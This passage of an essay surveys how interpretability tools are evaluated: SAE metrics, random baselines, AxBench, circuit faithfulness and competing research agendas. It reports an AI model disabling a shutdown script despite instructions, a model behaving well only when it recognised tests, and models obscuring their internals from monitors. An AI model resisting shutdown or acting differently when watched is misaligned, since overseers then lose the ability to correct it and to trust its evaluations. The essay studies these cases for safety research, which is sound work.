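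| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

SCR with 500 latents ranked the better SAEs lower. Even with 10 latents, it scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 10 latents switched off, TPP had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). Oddly, its correlation was higher (0.42) for features that the SAEs were too small to have learned. With 500 latents, both metrics fell as training went on. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics.

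This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were among the evaluations they did well on. Their results on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, where they did best, still support them.

The most reliable metric was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five. But even this metric was less reliable when Chanin made a routine kind of comparison, between four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting. For several metrics, including ordinary one-latent probing, a different SAE scored best with each of three training seeds, so the results from training each version only once would mostly have reflected chance.

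### SAEs on random networks and random SAEs

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied Adebayo and colleagues' idea to SAEs. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the randomized models and the originals, and scored the descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE.

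Explanation scores were similar for trained and random networks in many settings. The two curves overlapped in the largest model, and the gap was wider in small models. The test could give a negative result, since scores fell to near chance when each word got new random numbers every time it appeared.

A random network still passes on some of the structure of its input. If the word "Tuesday" is always encoded as the same numbers, some later part of the network will respond to "Tuesday", and a latent that does so is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be faithfully describing this simple behavior. The score missed how abstract the latents were. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers found this by measuring how a latent's activity was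 spread over different words, which takes little effort to add to an evaluation.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They first tested four ordinary SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71% of its variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

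In a test on a real language model, the SAE decoder started with random directions, and training could move each one only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on automated explanation (0.87 vs. 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 vs. 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 vs. 0.72).

However, these baselines are only partly random. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is enough to take it from no similarity with a true feature to a similarity of 0.6. When the researchers froze the random directions, the gap with fully trained SAEs was larger. One design had an explained variance of 0.58, compared with 0.85 after full training, and another scored about 0.6 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. Sparse probing still showed little or no difference. Reconstruction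 and RAVEL scores therefore reflect some of what training adds. Random directions appear to do well on one-latent probing because, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a judgment of SAEs.

### SAEs against simpler methods

A different approach is to compare SAEs with simpler methods on the same task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses two tasks. In detection, a method has to recognize texts that contain a concept. In steering, it has to make the model include the concept in its answers, which for an SAE means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations. The study used 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents.

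A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The detection figure is the chance that a method scores a text with the concept above one without it, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
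|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labeled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

*Difference in means* subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. It takes minutes to set up, and it beat SAEs at both tasks. SAEs did much better at detection when Wu and colleagues used labeled texts to choose the latent, so many of the published latent descriptions were apparently poor. They attribute the SAEs' weak results partly to these descriptions.

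The word-counting program scored 0.914 without using the model's internal activity, so a high detection score here is no evidence that a method has found anything in that activity. A steering test is harder to pass without using the model's internal activity because it requires changing what the model does.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They labeled latents using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag each post with its topics. For example, if a latent was active on most posts tagged "baseball" and few others, they labeled it "baseball". They also chose a steering strength for each latent separately. SAEs labeled this way came close to LoRA's steering performance on AxBench, though they still fell short of prompting.

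That is a large improvement, but the two studies test different things. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between latents and labels in each collection of posts. Their result shows that some latents steer well once found. A user who wants a particular concept may not find a latent for it among those 50.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using SAEs for a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Chanin describes the result as another case where SAEs lost to simpler methods. The team said in the title of its report that it was "deprioritising SAE research".

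The best remaining defense of SAEs is that these comparisons favor the other methods. Prompting and difference in means require us to know in advance which concept we are looking for. An SAE can in principle find a concept that nobody thought to test for, which could matter a great deal in a safety audit. This advantage is plausible but largely untested, because none of the metrics above measures discovery.

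### Circuits

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that researchers believe carries out one task. For example, the language model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers traced this behavior to 26 of the network's 144 attention heads.

To test such a claim, they keep the circuit's own activity and replace the activity of everything else, for example with activity from a sentence with other names. They then measure how strongly the model still prefers "Mary" to "John":

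Faithfulness = (circuit's preference − preference with everything replaced) ÷ (full model's preference − preference with everything replaced)

If the preference is 4.0 in the full model, 3.4 with only the circuit intact and 0.4 with everything replaced, faithfulness is (3.4 − 0.4) ÷ (4.0 − 0.4), or 0.83. Researchers also run the reverse test, in which they remove the circuit and check whether the preference disappears.

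These two tests apply sufficiency and comprehensiveness to parts of the network instead of words, and they have the same weakness. Replacing most of a network's activity puts it in a state it might never reach on ordinary text. The score also depends on what replaces the activity, such as zeros, an average or the activity from another sentence.

Averaging can hide errors too. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on each of two sentences, and the circuit's is 7 on one and 1 on the other. If replacing everything leaves a preference of 0, the average faithfulness is a perfect 1, although the circuit is badly wrong on both sentences. Calculating the score for each sentence separately would reveal these errors.

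Networks with a planted mechanism allow a more direct check. Tracr, for instance, translates a short program into the weights of a network, so researchers know which parts do what. If the planted circuit has five parts and a method returns eight, four of them correct, it has found 80% of the circuit, but half of the parts it returned are wrong. These networks are much tidier than ones that learned from data, so a method that fails on them is probably unreliable, but success is weaker evidence that it will work on a large language model.

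The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, combines both kinds of test. It compares methods on ordinary language models and on a small model with a known circuit. One part tests how well methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they find where a model holds a particular intermediate result, such as the carried digit in an addition. In the second part, a method trained on labeled examples did best, and SAE latents did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

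### Written descriptions of internal activity

Automated explanation scores measure how well a written description predicts when a latent is active, but they don't test what the latent does to the model's output. A description can be accurate about either the latent's activation or its effect and still be wrong about the other. In AxBench, using labeled texts to choose latents raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

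Jørgensen and Hansen therefore use steering as a second test. If a latent's label is "baseball", strengthening the latent should make the model write about baseball. This test changes the model, so it is much harder to pass by coincidence. They found that latents selected only by how well their activity matched a label were surprisingly good at steering the model toward the labeled topic.

A language model can also describe a model's activity at a single moment, such as while it reads a request, but the describer may be guessing from the request itself. A fair evaluation needs a control that is given the text but not the activity, like the word counts in AxBench or the WMT control that was given only the translation. If the control's descriptions are just as accurate, the score provides no evidence about the model's inner workings.

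### What an independent check can cover

The strongest checks compare a metric with an answer that the researchers planted. Researchers have tested comprehensiveness and sufficiency this way on modified film reviews. They have also tested four SAE metrics (reconstruction, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) on artificial features, and only sparse probing did reasonably well. Chanin couldn't test automated explanation scores or RAVEL this way, because both need real language and the artificial data contain none. The evidence on those two comes from random baselines, which can show that a metric is too easy to satisfy but not that a high score is correct.

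Zhou and Shah propose judging explanations by "demonstrable utility", meaning that having the explanation should make a measurable difference to somebody's work. They also cite studies that cast doubt on whether explanations help people find a model's false shortcuts, audit its fairness or make better decisions with it.

Planting a fault in a model would make it easy to measure whether an explanation tool helps engineers find faults. Researchers could train a skin cancer detector that relies on surgical markings, give it to two groups of engineers and let only one group use the tool. If both groups find the fault equally often, the tool has failed at this task, even if it scores well on the metrics above.

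## Whether interpretability should follow the same path

Interpretability has no equivalent of BLEU, an easy-to-compute score that nearly every paper reports, and researchers disagree about whether it should. A dispute that reached the news in October 2026 illustrates what working without one is like. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function that a person can recognize, counting a neuron's two directions of activity separately. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Both figures could be right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is much less than knowing what the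 network does with it. But nobody has defined "understanding the inner workings" well enough to check the second figure.

### Agree on scores and keep replacing them

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025 by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, comes closest to recommending BLEU's path. The author wants to understand neural networks fully and admits that "full understanding" has no watertight definition. The author points out that general intelligence has no such definition either, yet AI capabilities have advanced very quickly alongside the metrics used to measure them.

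The essay proposes two kinds of score. The first tests written descriptions of a model's parts. A program predicts each part's activity from its description, substitutes the predictions for the real activity, and measures how much worse the model performs. The second tests explanations of circuits with a method called causal scrubbing. If an explanation implies that a difference between two inputs shouldn't matter to a part of the network, the program replaces that part's activity on one input with its activity on the other. If the model's behavior changes, the explanation has left something out.

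The strictest versions of these tests give every existing method a score of zero, so they can't yet tell a good method from a bad one. The author therefore suggests starting with weaker versions and tightening them. The circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 for choosing between "Mary" and "John" has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 channels. The author's team has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. However, the team trained new models designed to have simple circuits, so it hasn't yet shown that ordinary models can be explained this way.

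Repeating an old result under a stricter test takes more work but doesn't make the paper look more impressive. The author recognizes this problem and hopes that the field will learn to value rigor more. Machine translation researchers proposed over a hundred new metrics in a decade but mostly kept reporting BLEU, so there is little reason to expect that change to happen by itself. A yearly competition like WMT, where the organizers choose the metrics, would probably work better than appealing to authors.

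### Measure success on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a different conclusion after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they could have progressed much faster if they had not judged SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. They could see the error falling but didn't know how low it had to be for any purpose, or what the remaining error meant. They learned more from testing predictions that could fail. For example, they expected a classifier built on a few SAE latents to generalize better to unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

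Nanda and colleagues now start from a real goal, which they call a North Star, and choose a task with a checkable result as a proxy for it. A task is good if success would change the researchers' minds about their progress toward the goal.

Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. A team led by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activity that went with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the simpler method. The 8% is good evidence that the 0% was wrong, but a less reliable estimate of the true rate, because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness and may have changed other things too.

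Practical tasks are also proxies. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. It could get a perfect benchmark score yet miss every lie that a model had planned more carefully. They recommend that researchers regularly look for ways a method could succeed at a task without achieving the task's goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that mostly supports their approach, objects that they never explain how to tell when this has happened.

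### Look before measuring

A third group thinks early scores would lead the field to pursue the wrong goal. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), argue that a single number works well for deciding between a few known hypotheses, but interpretability researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. For example, a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and measuring the listed sources more precisely would not have helped.

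They are especially critical of papers that define a metric and measure it carefully but never establish that it tracks the property of interest. They include their own work in this criticism. A change to their SAE training looked promising in summary statistics, and they realized the statistics were misleading only when they inspected individual features.

Cammarata's essay may describe a more serious case. In 2023 an Anthropic study rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. If the new figure of 90% is even roughly right, those early scores mostly reflected weak tools, and they misled anyone who took them as a reason to give up on neurons and train SAEs instead. Anyone who judged neural translation by its first BLEU scores would have been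 misled in the same way.

That condition may not hold, though, because the figures come from different models and different definitions of an interpretable neuron. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Cammarata also warns against optimizing any single "cleanliness" score. An earlier draft left the number out, but reviewers felt lost without it.

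Researchers doing open-ended study can wander for years, so Nanda and colleagues suggest setting a time limit, often about two weeks, and then trying to show that what they learned helps with some task. One commenter on their essay replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had kept to plans meant to produce useful results in ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and want some of the field to work that way, but they argue that curiosity already attracts more researchers than its results justify. Neither side has data on this, and examples like Newton and Darwin leave out the people whose curiosity led nowhere.

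### Persuasive but false explanations

A bilingual reader can compare a translation with its source and notice that the word "never" is missing. Nobody can read a network's activity that way, so people tend to judge an explanation of it by whether it makes sense, even though a false explanation can make a lot of sense.

An experiment by Nanda and colleagues shows how this can happen. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro math problems and told it that it would be shut down partway through. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although the natural explanation is that it was trying to preserve itself. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied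 every time.

This is strong evidence against a determined effort to avoid being shut down, but a weak preference for staying on that yields to a clear order would have produced the same result. The researchers showed that the first explanation could fit the behavior well and still fail a direct test, though they did not measure how many people would have believed it.

Experts' sense that an explanation is convincing can also be a poor test of whether it is true. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early relative of the network behind FID, in which a car detector fed into a group of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" among unrelated neurons to save space, and that later neurons would read it back out. The circuit became standard evidence that networks mix concepts together, which is a large part of the reason for training SAEs. Cammarata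 now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. If this is correct, a false explanation convinced much of the field for years. Otherwise, the new explanation is false and has already persuaded some enthusiastic readers.

Human ratings are a weaker standard for interpretability than for translation, unless the raters predict the model's behavior instead of saying which explanation they prefer.

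### Known answers are scarce

Translators can write a reference for almost any text, but interpretability researchers have no equivalent for what a large language model computes. They mostly know the right answer only for networks in which somebody planted a mechanism or a goal.

Nanda and colleagues are wary of such models. They think toy networks and models built to show a particular fault are so artificial that a study can easily end up describing quirks of how they were built. Yet one of their examples of a good task uses a model of this kind. Researchers trained a hidden goal into it, and other researchers who had not been told the goal tried to find it. These positions are compatible if success on a planted goal, like success on Tracr's planted circuits, counts only as a minimum requirement.

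We can partly get around the shortage by asking questions that require an intermediate step we can work out in advance. To name the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands, a model presumably has to represent Japan along the way, unless it has memorized the answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use intermediate steps to compare "lenses", tools that read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Their new lens surfaced these steps more reliably than two earlier ones. The evaluations are the team's own and cover only steps that somebody thought to look for, but they apply to ordinary models.

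### The cost of a wrong score

A wrong FID ranking leads someone to waste training time or publish a worse model, but an interpretability tool that wrongly indicates a model is safe may lead a company to give that model more access than it should have. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that potential harm grows with a system's access and the stakes of its task, while the limits of many monitoring techniques remain poorly understood.

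This affects both which metric people should choose and how carefully they should use it. A translation team can reasonably use an average, since a few bad sentences among thousands do little damage. But an average would be misleading for a safety tool that caught 99 harmless oddities and missed the one dangerous plan, because the tool would score 99%. For such a tool, misses on serious cases have to be reported separately.

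If a translation system tuned to BLEU exploits the metric's faults, people can still judge its translations. But a model trained to get a good interpretability score may change its internal activity so that the tool no longer detects a problem that is still there. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* calls this an incentive for obfuscation, which limits how useful any such signal can be, and thinks training on the signal is worse than using it to choose between options. Choosing is slower and weaker, but as the faulty outputs in the selection example showed, it can still favor whatever the score misses.

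The lessons from machine translation therefore apply only partly to interpretability. Easily computed scores should help interpretability researchers discard bad ideas quickly, as BLEU helped translation teams. But researchers found BLEU's mistakes because people judged translation systems at WMT every year, and interpretability has no routine check that is as strong.

### What Anthropic aims at now

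Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announces that the team now favors research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that we may soon learn less from reading what a model writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

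The team mainly aims to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behavior to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize. This position is close to the DeepMind team's, but the methods differ. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds tasks with checkable results useful as a final test but is wary of letting them guide the research. WMT's yearly human evaluation served as a similar final test.

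Tools that translate a model's activity into text illustrate the approach. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model. The first describes some of the model's internal activity in writing, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. This reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, but in all three Claude models tested, the descriptions became more informative on separate evaluations as training went on.

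Optimizing reconstruction seems to have improved the explanations here, although reconstruction had been a poor guide for SAEs. This may be because both copies already use words in their ordinary senses. In principle, they could still drift toward using words in ways a human reader would misunderstand, and the reconstruction score would not show it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods, which is the right precaution. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and test monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

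### Choosing metrics for one goal

Suppose a team is building a tool to help people find hidden objectives in language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a new tool on a similar task by having AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it. The following design uses people instead of AI agents for the decisive test.

The team trains a different hidden objective into each of 20 models. It gives 20 others a similar amount of extra training on harmless material, so that auditors can't pick out the altered models just by noticing signs of extra training. Two groups of auditors then examine all 40 without knowing which are which, and only one group has the tool. Suppose they get these results:

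| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objectives correctly named | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| False alarms on clean models | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

With the tool, auditors found six more hidden objectives but also reported four more that didn't exist. A team that published only the first row of the table would leave out these false alarms. Twenty models of each kind are too few to rule out chance, but if the rates held and 10 in every 1,000 real models had a hidden objective, auditors with the tool would find 7 of them and raise 297 false alarms. Only about 2% of their alarms would be right, compared with about 4% without the tool. A clean report would be slightly more reassuring with the tool, lowering the chance of a hidden objective from 1% to 0.4% rather than to 0.7%.

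Each alarm therefore needs a follow-up test. The auditors write down how they expect the model's behavior on new prompts to change if they suppress the activity that supposedly carries the objective. They then suppress it and compare the result with their prediction. As a control, they suppress random directions of equal strength.

Audits like these are too slow for daily work, so the team also needs a quick score. A language model can grade how well the tool's output matches each objective planted in a separate set of development models. The team subtracts the grade that a control receives when it reads the same text but cannot see the model's internal activity. The team never trains the audited models on any of these scores.

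Before starting, the team also writes down what would make it stop using each metric, which answers the objection in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*:

| Metric | Sign that it should be retired |
|---|---|
| Quick score, minus the text-only control | It rises for two versions in a row while auditors find no more objectives |
| Extra objectives found with the tool | Auditors without the tool find nearly all of them |
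| False alarms on clean models | Auditors can tell altered models from clean ones without being able to name the objective |
| Prediction of what suppression will do | Explanations borrowed from other models pass about as often as the correct ones |

When a metric stops being useful, its replacement should fix the specific problem. If auditors without the tool find nearly all the planted objectives, the team should plant ones that are harder to find. If auditors can recognize altered models by side effects of the training, the team has to change how it plants the objectives. It should also hold out a few models that another group prepared with a different method, and use them rarely so that nobody can tune the tool to them.

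Planted objectives may be unlike real ones, and none of these signs would reveal that. To check for this, the team can keep a list of faults that other people discover in ordinary models, such as Sonnet 4.5's good behavior in tests it recognized, and have auditors try the tool on each model before they learn what the fault was. If newer versions of the tool keep finding more planted objectives but no more of these real faults, the team should retire the whole set.
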